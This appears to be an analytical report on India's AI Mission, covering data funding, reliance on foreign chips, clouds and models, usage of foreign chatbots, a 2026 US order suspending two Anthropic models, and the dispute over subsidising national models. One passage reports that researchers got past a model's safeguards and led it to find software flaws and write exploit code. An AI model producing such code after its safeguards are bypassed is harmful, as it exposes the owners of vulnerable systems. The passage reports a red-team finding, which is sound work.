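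Machine translation of the kind Nvidia has used is a cheaper source of Indian-language text, but it adds to the machine-written material that worries Sahdev.

The 1.9 per cent understates public spending on Indian-language data. Bhashini, which is separate from the Mission, helped to pay for IndicVoices along with MeitY, according to the dataset's page on Hugging Face. The dataset allocation was mainly for a website where others could share data they already had. In July 2026, for instance, the ministry for traditional medicine agreed to add health datasets to AIKosh for two years, with no financial commitment, according to ANI's *IndiaAI, Ayush Ministry Partner for AI in Traditional Healthcare* (2026). Agreements like this can bring in existing data, but they don't fund new recordings in languages that have little.

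The low use of the Mission's GPUs is a better reason than the falling price of chips to spend more on data. Because the Mission pays only for GPU time that projects use, a larger compute budget would probably go unspent. Moving 1 per cent of the compute allocation, about Rs 46 crore, would increase the dataset budget by 23 per cent. If recording and transcribing an hour of speech cost Rs 5,000, which is a guess, that money would pay for about 91,000 hours, nearly four times as many as IndicVoices has. The Mission would need a programme to collect the recordings, because AIKosh receives only what institutions choose to give it.

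More open data would not necessarily make India less dependent on foreign models. The IndicVoices licence allows commercial use by anyone who gives credit, so Google and OpenAI can train on it too. That would help Konkani or Santali speakers, but it could make foreign models more attractive in India. The government is considering a trial at IIT Hyderabad of "data trusts", which would store datasets securely and set rules for their use, according to IANS's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026). A trust could give Indian developers access first, but researchers elsewhere would then find it harder to use the data or check its quality.

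## How much India still relies on foreign chips, models and services

More than 100 million people in India were using ChatGPT every week by February 2026. None of the Mission's developers seems to have published a user count for an Indian chatbot. The Mission has supported new Indian models and brought customers to Indian cloud companies. But the chips still come from American companies, and there is no public evidence that many people have switched from American models to Indian ones.

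An AI service depends on several layers of technology, and India can be fairly independent in one layer while relying almost entirely on foreign suppliers in another. Losing a foreign supplier would also affect India sooner in some layers than in others.

| Layer | Where India gets it | If foreign suppliers stopped | What the Mission has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | American companies, which have most of them made in Taiwan | Installed chips keep working, but India can't buy newer ones | More foreign chips in Indian data centres |
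| Software that runs the chips | Nvidia and international open-source projects | Installed copies keep working, but updates may stop | Very little |
| Cloud services | Indian and American companies | Capacity rented from American companies could go the same day | More GPUs on offer from Indian companies |
| Models | Closed American models, and open-weight ones from China, America and India | Closed models stop at once, while downloaded ones keep working | New Indian models, but no measured shift in use |
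| Applications | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Indian services such as Sarvam's Indus | Foreign services stop at once | No measured change |

### Chips and the software that runs them

Nvidia made most of the GPUs in the Mission's first round, and the other makers on the list are also American. India's reliance on foreign companies for AI chips is therefore close to 100 per cent. The Mission has not reduced this reliance, and its subsidies for using these chips have helped bring more of them into the country.

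The US government can restrict India's future purchases of Nvidia chips, but an Indian company that already owns an H100 can keep using it regardless of US policy, and Nvidia has said that its chips have no remote off switch. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the most advanced ones. American export rules can still cover them because the rules apply to some goods made abroad with American technology. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule that would have limited India's purchases of advanced chips. The Trump administration dropped it in May, days before companies had to comply.

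A chip embargo would hurt India gradually. Sarvam could train its planned trillion-parameter model on about as many H100s as it has already used, and the first round alone offered more than 14,000 H100s and H200s. But those chips will become outdated as American developers move on to newer ones. Users who switch to an Indian model can immediately stop relying on an American model company, but the model's developer will still need American chips to train a competitive successor.

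S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said in June 2026 that countries need "at least three or four reliable and trusted sources of supply" for important technologies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. India has four suppliers of AI chips, but the US government could restrict all of them. Buying from Huawei instead would give the Chinese government the same power.

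India also wants its own GPU. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister, said in early 2025 that it could be ready in three to five years. No prototype, specification or production date seems to be public. Even a good Indian design would probably need a foreign factory at first. TSMC makes the H100 with a 4-nanometre process, while Tata planned its large chip factory at Dholera in Gujarat for 28-nanometre and older processes, about a decade behind TSMC's.

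India also depends on foreign software, though this is less obvious. Developers usually write their training programs in PyTorch, an open-source framework that began at Meta. On an Nvidia chip, PyTorch passes the arithmetic to Nvidia's CUDA software, which turns it into instructions for the chip. Anyone can keep and modify a copy of PyTorch, but CUDA belongs to Nvidia and officially runs only on its chips. A developer who moves to AMD chips has to replace CUDA with other software and may have to rewrite and retest any code tuned for CUDA.

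Indian developers rely on foreign software to build AI models, though no statistic measures this dependence well. Sarvam and BharatGen both trained models with Nvidia's software, and Business Today's *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) lists software frameworks, along with computing and platforms, as areas of foreign dependence. The risk is smaller than with chips, because installed copies would keep working if India lost access to new ones, and much of the other software is open source.

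### Servers in India, models from America

The Mission has probably reduced foreign dependence most in cloud services. Through its portal, researchers can train models in Indian companies' data centres instead of renting from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Ola Krutrim, which is outside the Mission, has moved from building foundation models to selling cloud services and reported revenue of Rs 300 crore for the 2026 financial year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. There is no reliable public figure for how Indian spending on AI computing is split between domestic and foreign clouds, so it is hard to say how much the Mission has changed that split.

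American companies are also moving into Indian data centres. OpenAI (2026) announced in February that it would be the first customer of HyperVault, the data-centre business of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). The agreement starts with 100 megawatts and could grow to 1 gigawatt. If an Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 100 megawatts would power roughly 67,000 of them. OpenAI's initial capacity in India could be larger than everything the Mission had onboarded by June 2026. OpenAI would probably use newer chips, which each need more power but do much more work.

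OpenAI says the data centres will let it meet Indian rules on where data is kept, including for government work. Its models are also available through Amazon's Bedrock service, which processes the requests in India (杨, 2026, *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场*). But OpenAI would still own the weights and have to obey American law, so a US order forbidding foreigners to use a model would also apply in India.

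### How many Indians use each service

The companies publish different kinds of figures, and none of them allows a calculation of market share.

| Service | Latest figures for India | Date | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | More than 100 million weekly users | February 2026 | Number who pay |
| ChatGPT | Most weekly users of any country, and twice as many as in January | November 2026 | Total |
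| Claude | 5.8% of world use of Claude.ai, second to the United States | November 2025 | Number of users |
| Claude | Annual rate of revenue twice that of October 2025 | February 2026 | Amount |
| Gemini | – | – | Users and payments |
| Indus (Sarvam) | – | – | Users, downloads and payments |
| Other Mission models | – | – | Users and payments |

ChatGPT's growth in India is the clearest trend. In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called India the company's second-largest market. By November, he was saying India had more users than the United States, Madhyamam reported.

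Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI in India, said that month that weekly users had doubled since January, but gave no total. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) warns against calculating a new total from this, because OpenAI has not published the January figure. If that figure was close to February's 100 million, India would now have around 200 million weekly users, about one person in seven.

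Many Indian users of ChatGPT pay nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a plan costing less than $5 a month, and then gave a free year of it to Indians who signed up from 4 November. The first of those free years ended in November 2026, just as Singh was describing the difficulty of turning users into subscribers. OpenAI can also earn money from people who don't want to pay, because it decided in August 2026 to show advertisements to Indian users of the Free and Go plans (Gupta, 2026, *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*). Someone who uses ChatGPT because it is free could easily switch to a better free service. But an Indian rival would have to pay the computing costs of that service, and OpenAI can afford to do so for much longer.

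India also has more students using ChatGPT than any other country, according to *India is OpenAI's biggest student market globally* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). This could matter more in the long run than the number of subscribers, because students may keep using ChatGPT in their first jobs.

Claude has a smaller and more technical user base. About half of its use in India is for software work, compared with about 30 per cent worldwide, and start-ups account for a third of Indian conversations with Claude Code, its programming tool, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Is Now Claude's No. 2 Market and Its Most Technical*. India accounted for 7.2 per cent of Claude's worldwide use in September 2025, according to the same article, and 5.8 per cent two months later, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue in India was growing quickly over roughly the same period, according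 to CRN Asia's *Anthropic opens India office as revenue doubles, enterprise adoption of Claude accelerates*, so India's share probably fell because use grew faster elsewhere.

India is Claude's second-largest market mainly because it has so many people. Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage, but leads in coding* (2026) reports that India came 98th of 116 countries on Anthropic's usage index, with a score of 0.28, which means Indians use Claude a little over a quarter as much per person as the world average. Usage has plenty of room to grow, and whether India's dependence rises or falls will depend on which company supplies that growth.

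Google doesn't seem to have published a user count for Gemini in India. In late 2025, Reliance Jio began offering eligible mobile customers 18 free months of Google's paid Gemini plan. Jio's parent company, Jio Platforms, supplies GPUs to the Mission, so the Jio group is helping both the government's programme and one of the foreign services that Indian models would have to replace.

There are almost no usage figures for Indian models. Sarvam has not published the number of people who use or pay for Indus. AIKosh, where BharatGen shares Param2, counts its registered users, but one of them could be a company that serves a million customers. People may also speak to Sarvam's models on a bank's telephone line without knowing it. The lack of figures therefore doesn't mean that nobody uses Indian models. But most start-ups would be keen to announce a million weekly users, and even that many would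 give Indus only 1 per cent of ChatGPT's February total.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off an American model. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws.

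On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, nearly 3 a.m. in India, and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models remained available.

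Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, prompted it. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company repeated the exercise with other models and found that weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order kept Indians from using an American model for something they could do with a Chinese one.

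The Commerce Department eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to the letter quoted by Fortune (2026), and Anthropic says these were American organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The public got Fable 5 back the next day. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

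### What Indian users lost

Few Indian companies can have come to depend on Fable 5, because the public had been able to use it for only three days before the suspension. Work built on older Claude models could continue. The Next Web nevertheless described the suspension as a blow to Indian companies that had built their work around Claude. There is no public count of Indian services that failed because of the order. An AI-written assessment in the OECD's incident monitor, under the heading *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026), classed the access dispute as a possible future harm and identified no current harm.

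The suspension was more serious as a precedent. TCS had announced a day earlier that it would give Claude to 50,000 employees. If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, or had come a year later, it could have stopped work at many companies at once. Americans lost access too, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note from an American law firm, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. With such controls, a company could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, and the US government would face much less pressure from American customers to reverse it.

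Mythos 5 was probably the greater loss for India's security. In April, the payment companies Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97, which runs Paytm, had asked Anthropic for an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). The Wire cites a report from early June that India had joined a select group of countries with access to it. But Krishnan said a few weeks later that India was exploring participation in Glasswing, so any access was probably limited.

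Accounts differ on whether the controls on Mythos 5 ended. Anthropic says the US government lifted them on 30 June. Gupta (2026), in the Financial Express article *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, says Washington kept them and that only the original Glasswing participants could use the model. Anthropic may be referring to the legal order and Gupta to the list of partners, since Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about admitting more foreign organisations. Under either account, an Indian bank that wasn't on the list couldn't use the model.

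### An assurance and a fallback

Krishnan raised the matter in Washington while attending a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains that India had joined in February. The Tribune quotes him as saying "we can't have abrupt cutoffs" in a technology that India is expected to use. He received an assurance that the US would not withdraw access once it had provided it.

The assurance is weak protection. The public evidence for it is Krishnan's own account of the talks, not a signed agreement. When the Americans gave it on 24 June, Fable 5 was still unavailable, though Indians had been able to use it two weeks earlier. The Tribune reported that the assurance was for "trusted partners", which leaves Washington to decide who qualifies. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told the Financial Express that India should ask for the treatment given to allies,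 or at least for transparent rules, instead of accepting access at American discretion.

Krishnan said MeitY had also begun testing critical government code with other AI models that were 60 to 70 per cent as capable as Mythos. He did not name the models or explain how the ministry had measured their capability. Gupta describes them as "alternative frontier AI models" and mentions work on Indian frontier models separately, so they were probably foreign. If so, the government's first response to losing an American model was to use other foreign ones. That was sensible in an emergency, but it suggests the Mission had not yet produced a suitable replacement.

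Gupta reports that Indian businesses were also increasingly evaluating the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which they could run on servers in India. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, argued for smaller and open models, including Chinese ones. Using open models would have worked in June because downloaded copies keep running, but companies could still lose access to future versions. The Carnegie Endowment (April 2025) reported a strong view among people it consulted that US export controls should not apply to open-weight models, and that the US should reassure Indian developers about this.

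The episode also strengthened calls for India to build its own frontier models, because supporters could now point to an actual cut-off instead of a possible one. Business Today contrasted Vivek Raghavan's warnings with the view of Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani, who wanted India to be the world's capital of AI uses. The investor Mohandas Pai proposed a state fund of Rs 50,000 crore a year, about 24 times the Mission's average annual budget. The suspension is good evidence that relying on one closed foreign model is risky, but weaker evidence that India must train its own, since a company running Qwen on an Indian server would have been just as safe from the June order as one running Sarvam 105B.

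### Raghavan's objection to counting users

Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, returned to the subject at the Bengaluru Tech Summit on 17 November 2026. People are proud that India is ChatGPT's largest user, he said, but "that is not a good thing". He argued that Indians send their data abroad, where companies use it to improve models that Indians then pay to use. He compared this with the colonial trade in which India exported cotton and imported cloth, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Business Today made the same point in its headline, *India's ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026).

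India's dependence on foreign AI, as measured by the number of people using ChatGPT, has grown since the Mission began releasing models. The same number is a poor measure of India's success in AI, because a country can have hundreds of millions of users and no ability to build a model.

The cotton comparison fits less well. A bale of cotton sent to Lancashire was no longer available to a weaver in India, whereas a conversation with ChatGPT doesn't use up anything an Indian company already had. The user also gets a service in return, often for free. But Indian companies miss the chance to learn from the conversation, because only OpenAI has the record. That is a real disadvantage for Sarvam, which would benefit from millions of examples of how Indians ask questions.

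OpenAI also doesn't train on all the data. Its usual terms let people opt out, and exclude business customers' data by default. Processing requests in India would address the complaint that data leaves the country, but OpenAI could still train on consumers' conversations. Raghavan's argument depends mainly on who may use the data, which the server's location doesn't determine.

Counting users also treats a student who asks one question a week the same as a bank whose programmers use a model all day, a weakness Raghavan did not mention. Tata plans to give ChatGPT Enterprise to hundreds of thousands of TCS employees. They would add less than 1 per cent to the February user count, but TCS could come to depend on the service far more than most individuals do. TCS has also signed up with Anthropic, which protects it if either OpenAI or Anthropic has a technical failure, but not if an American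 order covers both.

A better test of dependence is how long an organisation would take to restore a service after losing its model. A student could move from ChatGPT to another chatbot in minutes. Gupta reports that a bank that uses AI to check transactions would need new performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification. Departments could find out how long they would need by running an important service for a day on a model they control, which would also show them which Indian models are good enough.

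Raghavan listed four things that would spread AI in India: Indian languages, voice, low data costs and design for large numbers of people. He said that 57 per cent of people prefer to use AI in their own language. Foreign companies are pursuing similar aims. OpenAI's Singh said the company was concentrating on Hindi and regional languages, voice, and cheap Android phones. Anthropic has collected better training data in ten Indian languages and is working with Karya, a non-profit that also makes language datasets with IndiaAI, on tests of farming and legal tasks. If the foreign companies succeed, more Indians will benefit from AI, and India's dependence on them will grow.

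Raghavan also has a commercial interest here. On the day of his speech, Sarvam opened Token Factory, its previously announced inference layer. It gives customers Sarvam's own models and foreign ones through a single connection and runs them on GPUs in India. A customer who chooses a Chinese model there keeps the data in the country but still, in Raghavan's terms, imports the intelligence. Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, nevertheless takes a positive view. That view is fair for the cloud layer, where the customer pays an Indian company instead of an American one. HCLTech, which led Sarvam's fund-raising according to Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026), is not relying on Indian models alone, since it is also one of OpenAI's partners in India.

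### What the government has decided about foreign models

India has not banned foreign AI models from government work. Business Standard, citing unnamed officials, reported on 9 November 2026 that the government was likely to push for more use of Indian models and AI agents in critical areas it owns or runs, such as defence and aerospace.

Officials had asked some sectors, including defence, to review how they could use systems developed under the Mission. This was the only step the report described as already taken. One official said the push could extend to asking critical central and state departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models and agents completely, but the report mentioned no order, starting date or list of departments.

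A ban on models "developed by" foreign companies could cover Qwen or OpenAI's gpt-oss running on a defence computer with no internet connection, even though neither a foreign company nor its government could turn that copy off. A ban on foreign online services would be narrower and would directly address the risk that appeared in June. The government would also have to decide whether an Indian company's adaptation of a foreign model counts as Indian. If it does, departments could comply without using any model trained from scratch in India.

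A preference for Indian models would be easier to introduce than a ban on foreign ones. A department could try an Indian model first and use another if it failed a published test. This would give Indian developers government customers, and perhaps the first solid usage figures for their models, without forcing a hospital or an air base to accept a tool that didn't work.

A complete ban on foreign models could stop some of India's cybersecurity work. In July, MeitY was testing critical code with models that were probably foreign. Sarvam plans to use its trillion-parameter model for coding, cybersecurity and other jobs that, according to Business Standard's report of Raghavan's speech, small models can't do. Sarvam had not released the model when Raghavan spoke.

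## The dispute over paying for national models

On 17 November 2026, Vivek Raghavan warned India against importing intelligence. The same day, his company opened a service that sells access to Chinese AI models. The backlash gave a concrete case to an older argument over whether the Indian government should pay companies to train national models at all.

Four views are common on whether India should pay for national models. Raghavan wants India to own its models. Nandan Nilekani, the Infosys co-founder, thinks India will gain more by applying AI. The columnist Rajeev Srinivasan wants services that no foreign government or company can switch off. The fourth view, from an article on Business Standard's Hindi opinion page, is that the state should fund people and research and leave models to private firms.

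### What Sarvam is selling

Token Factory runs AI models for businesses, which pay per token instead of managing their own GPUs. Business Standard named seven models in the catalogue, all open-weight and running on GPUs in India. Five are Chinese: two from DeepSeek, two versions of GLM 5.3 from Z.ai, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI. The other two are Sarvam 105B and Google's Gemma 4.

A model processes the whole prompt, including any earlier conversation, before it generates an answer one token at a time. Much of the prompt processing is repetitive, because a company's chatbot may start every conversation with the same long instructions. Sarvam's Token Factory saves computing by storing the results and reusing them. Its interface follows OpenAI's format, so a programmer can move an application from OpenAI to Sarvam, or from Sarvam to another provider that uses the format, by changing a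 web address and the name of a model.

Sarvam was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day on one DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). At that rate, V4.1 Flash processes as many tokens in 27 days as Sarvam used to train its 105B model. Some of this business probably predates the launch, since Sarvam had an inference platform by August, according to Dhruvaraj's *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (2026).

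There seems to be no matching figure for Sarvam 105B. Such a figure would be unusually good evidence, because customers who can choose either model from the same list at published prices show which one they think is worth paying for.

### The complaint about public money

Critics online asked why Sarvam was now selling DeepSeek after building its 105B model with subsidised GPUs. The government had encouraged them to expect otherwise in February, when the Press Information Bureau wrote that Sarvam was "reducing reliance on foreign AI systems".

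Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's other co-founder, gave a commercial reason, saying that building models takes a lot of capital and that selling tokens brings in revenue to pay for it. He said Sarvam would keep building models for India.

A rough calculation suggests this could work. If customers paid an average of Rs 10 per million tokens, Sarvam's list price for input to its own model, the DeepSeek traffic alone would bring in about Rs 164 crore a year. The main training run for Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model would cost about Rs 90 crore, based on the earlier estimate of its size and the GPU price in Sarvam's 2025 bill. To cover that with a year's revenue, Sarvam would have to keep more than half of the revenue after paying for chips and electricity, which is a lot for a business with many competitors. It would also need money for trial runs, which can easily cost more than the final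 one.

Raghavan's reason was that conversations with a DeepSeek model on Sarvam's servers stay in India. That addresses his complaint about exporting data, but not about importing intelligence.

According to Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026), Kumar said the subsidy was for training the 105B model and went to the companies that supplied the GPUs, so Sarvam never received the cash. He added that Token Factory runs on separate GPUs that Sarvam obtained with private money.

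The first point is weak, because a company that gets Rs 100 of computing for Rs 60 is better off by Rs 40 whoever receives the payment. The second is stronger but incomplete. Without the subsidy, Sarvam would have had to spend more of its investors' money on training, leaving less for Token Factory's chips, but the same is true of any company that gets help with one project and then starts another. If the government wanted to stop beneficiaries from selling foreign models, it needed to write that into the contract, which isn't public.

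According to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, the government had by 25 November denied any misuse of the Mission's support by Sarvam, saying that the aid was for developing Indian models and that the company's commercial services were separate. On the available facts, the government is right. It paid for computing to train a model, and Sarvam trained two and published the weights of both. But it was a mistake to say that releasing a model had reduced foreign dependence before anyone had measured which models people were using.

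### Champions without an industry

Srinath Sridharan, a corporate adviser, and Anand Venkatanarayanan, a security researcher, think the critics picked the wrong target. Both accept that Sarvam should answer for how it uses public support. But they argue that its choices follow from a policy of giving scarce resources to a few firms that committees select, without building the industry those firms would need around them. The industry they describe would consist of companies making chips, software libraries, data banks, security products and inference services, with enough freedom and patient capital that many of them could fail.

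They cite an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals on the Mission's compute portal up to 8 October 2026. Model builders had 16 of the approvals and 83 per cent of the promised subsidies (Rs 1,058 crore of Rs 1,275 crore). Their average was Rs 66 crore per approval, compared with about Rs 75 lakh for the other 288. Researchers, students and fellows together got Rs 10 crore, or 0.8 per cent, and some researchers got Rs 18.

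The Rs 18 subsidy may come from somebody's first test of the system. At the 40 per cent rate, it implies a bill of Rs 45, which buys less than half an hour on an average GPU. The 83 per cent is partly a result of how much computing a large model needs. Dividing Sarvam's allotment among a hundred start-ups might have produced a hundred small experiments, but it would not have produced a 105B model.

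Their argument still holds despite this objection, because most of the Mission's GPUs were idle. Giving researchers ten times as much would have cost about Rs 90 crore more and taken nothing from Sarvam. Competition from model builders for the same chips therefore doesn't explain why researchers' share stayed at 0.8 per cent.

They give security as an example of a missing industry. Criminal marketplaces now sell prompts, answers and reasoning stolen from inference providers, reportedly for around $1,000 a terabyte. The material can include passwords for code repositories and the internal addresses of banking systems. India has no mature security standard for such providers, and few Indian start-ups sell ways of checking them. This matters for Token Factory because keeping data in India protects it from being used to train a foreign company's models but doesn't prevent theft, so a bank would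 also need to see a security audit.

The effects of the policy they prefer are harder to judge. Indian start-ups may be avoiding AI security because they can't get computing power, or because Indian banks won't pay for it. A survey of companies that the Mission refused, or that never applied, would help distinguish between these explanations. If most of them lacked customers, spreading the subsidy more widely would not create an AI security industry.

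### Owning, renting and downloading

Raghavan argues for national models on the premise that India must either build its own or rent from foreigners, who will set the terms. Kumar made a similar argument in Business Today's *'Don't confuse access with ownership'* (2026), after the US restricted access to two of Anthropic's models in June. Both men run a company that would benefit if the government agreed with them.

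A company can also use a model without owning or renting it. On Token Factory, Sarvam runs a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model. Owning a model doesn't end dependence on foreign suppliers. NVIDIA says Sarvam used its chips, training software, networking equipment and Nemotron datasets.

Raghavan's side has a good answer to the point about downloading. A downloaded model will become outdated, and building a team that can train its successor can take years, so it would be too late to start once Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights.

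On this view, the subsidy is a kind of insurance. The Rs 1,058 crore promised to model builders is about Rs 7.50 for each person in India, which is cheap if it keeps several capable teams at work. This is a reason to pay for people and their practice at building models, but a hospital needn't use the resulting model while a better one is free to download.

The case for paying for an Indian model depends on whether strong open-weight models continue to appear. Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek were all still being updated in 2026, so for now an Indian model mostly protects against losing access to such models in the future. Raghavan's argument would be much stronger if their licences became more restrictive or the delay before their weights are released grew.

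### Nilekani and the value of applications

Nilekani's position has changed little in 2026. In August he told a policy forum in Delhi that the West was concentrating on bigger models, chips and data centres, but that "infrastructure eventually gets commoditised", according to IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026). He expects the profit to move to applications, and thinks India's experience with large public digital systems will help it deliver AI in farming, health and education. He wants these services to work by voice and in people's own languages. He objected to focusing "solely" on frontier models, which leaves room for building some of them.

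Nilekani also has a commercial interest. He is non-executive chairman of Infosys, which earns money by fitting other companies' technology, including AI models, to its customers' needs. Like Raghavan, whose company sells models, he recommends that India do more of what his own company does.

The June restriction is the obvious difficulty for Nilekani's argument, since an application can stop working when its model does. In October he in effect replied that "you cannot bottle this technology" and that many companies will supply it, according to IANS's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026).

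He is probably right about ordinary tasks, because a company that lost access to one model in June could switch to another. He is not yet right about the most capable models. The US government did restrict access to Mythos 5, and Indian payment companies that wanted to use Mythos models to find flaws in their software had no equivalent alternative. Prices also suggest that models are not yet a commodity, since many customers still pay OpenAI several times what Sarvam charges per token.

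Knowing how the money from a finished service is divided would settle the dispute. For example, a hospital might pay Rs 100 for an AI system. If Rs 10 goes to the model's supplier and the rest to the Indian company that built and maintains the system, Nilekani's strategy is working. If the supplier can raise its share to Rs 50 because the hospital has no alternative, Raghavan's comparison with a colony begins to fit. Indian IT companies must know these figures for their own contracts, but they don't publish them.

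*An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty* (Aneja, 2026) also argues that India should make AI useful instead of competing to build the best model, provided that it measures what the technology does for people and manages its dependence deliberately. The first condition is a fair demand on Nilekani's camp, because the Mission's 20 deployed solutions show that a country can't claim to be the capital of AI uses by counting pilots.

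### A system that nobody can switch off

Srinivasan (2026), in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, says India need not choose between building a frontier model and being a customer forever. He defines sovereignty as the ability to keep working when something outside India's control changes, such as a price, a licence or an embargo. He argues that India should own "enough of each layer" that no decision in Washington, Beijing or Silicon Valley can shut down an Indian hospital, court or farm advice service.

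He also worries that the global boom in AI investment may end badly. A supplier could then fail or raise its prices without any government being involved, and India would regret having spent its money on whatever was fashionable. He would therefore fund things that last, including older predictive methods for jobs such as forecasting demand and scoring credit.

The word "enough" in this proposal is too vague. If it is read strictly, India fails at the first layer because it relies on foreign companies for its AI chips, but under a looser reading a ministry could justify any project as a contribution to some layer.

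Srinivasan's targets for 2030 address part of this objection. They include tested fallback systems for critical services. A test can show, for example, whether a court's translation service keeps working on its backup model.

Another of his targets, at least two credible sovereign models, fits less well with his own definition. If a downloaded Chinese or American model kept the court running, the court would pass his test without any Indian model. The tests could show whether Indian models are needed. If foreign open-weight models proved adequate in Hindi but failed in Odia or Santali, the government would know to pay for an Indian model that handles those languages.

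### Leaving models to private firms

In *Sovereign AI*, an article on Business Standard's Hindi opinion page, Raj (2026) argues that India does not need to build its own model. Raj says the government should support human capital, financial reform, international cooperation and private innovation.

Private companies are already building most of the Mission's models and will own them. So the disagreement is over whether the state should choose and subsidise companies, or improve conditions for everyone and let investors choose.

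One argument against Raj is that investors may not pay for an Odia model that earns little, or for a team whose main value is as insurance for the country. Even a company with private money may move away from building models, as Ola Krutrim did when it turned to selling cloud services.

Investors, however, were willing to give Sarvam far more than the state had. Business Today reported in June that the company had raised $300 million, half of it from HCLTech. The next month, Entrepreneur India put the figure at $234 million, perhaps because some of the money had yet to arrive.

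But they did so after Sarvam had released two models trained on subsidised GPUs. Sarvam had already raised $41 million in 2023, before the Mission. The subsidy may have given investors the proof they wanted, or they may have been ready to invest anyway as AI companies everywhere became more valuable. If private money pays for all the computing for Sarvam's trillion-parameter model, the case for subsidising the company again will be weak, though a newer company without a track record might still need the help.

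### How far India is outspent

The Mission's outlay of about $1.25 billion averages $250 million a year. By comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $7 billion on computing in 2024. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 indicates how much money is now available to frontier companies. A Business Standard headline put the sale at $81.3 billion, although the company will spend the money over several years.

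| Sum | $ million | Compared with an average Mission year |
|---|---|---|
| Mission spending to December 2025 | 32 | 0.13 |
| Subsidy promised to all model builders by October 2026 | 122 | 0.5 |
| **Mission's average yearly outlay** | **250** | **1** |
| Sarvam's 2026 funding round | 300 | 1.2 |
| Mission's five-year outlay | 1,250 | 5 |
| OpenAI's computing in 2024 | 7,000 | 28 |
| Anthropic's share sale, November 2026 | 81,300 | 325 |

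Sarvam's investors put more than twice as much into one company as the Mission has promised in computing to all its model builders. Yet OpenAI's computing bill for the year, two years ago, was 23 times the size of Sarvam's funding round. Even together, the Indian state and Indian investors are not close to matching a frontier company's spending.

Indian AI leaders often cite DeepSeek as a reason for hope. According to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, MeitY called for proposals to build foundation models ten days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and several of those leaders said the company's low spending had inspired them. DeepSeek said the final training of V3, the model R1 is built on, cost $5.6 million.

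That figure leaves out research and failed experiments, which take most of the money. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its $7 billion on research and training, and that only a minority of this went on the final runs of models it released. Sarvam's allotment followed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with about 5 per cent going to the main training of its two models. India can afford to train a large model, but it can't afford as many experiments as OpenAI to learn how to train a better one.

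### Do small models avoid the problem?

One way around the gap in spending is to build smaller, specialised models. In July 2026 Vivek Wadhwa, a technology entrepreneur, argued that AI's future growth depends on them. Vinod Dham, an engineer who worked on Intel's Pentium chip, replied that India must master foundation models first. Both arguments appear in Hindustan Times' *Become creators, not just consumers of tech* (2026). Dham's position doesn't require India to outspend America or China either, because the aim is to acquire the skill, not to have the largest model in the world.

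Small models are affordable. By the rule used earlier for Sarvam 105B, training a model like BharatGen's Param-1 takes about 80,000 GPU hours, which would cost Rs 1.1 crore at the price in Sarvam's bill. A university department or a medium-sized company could raise that.

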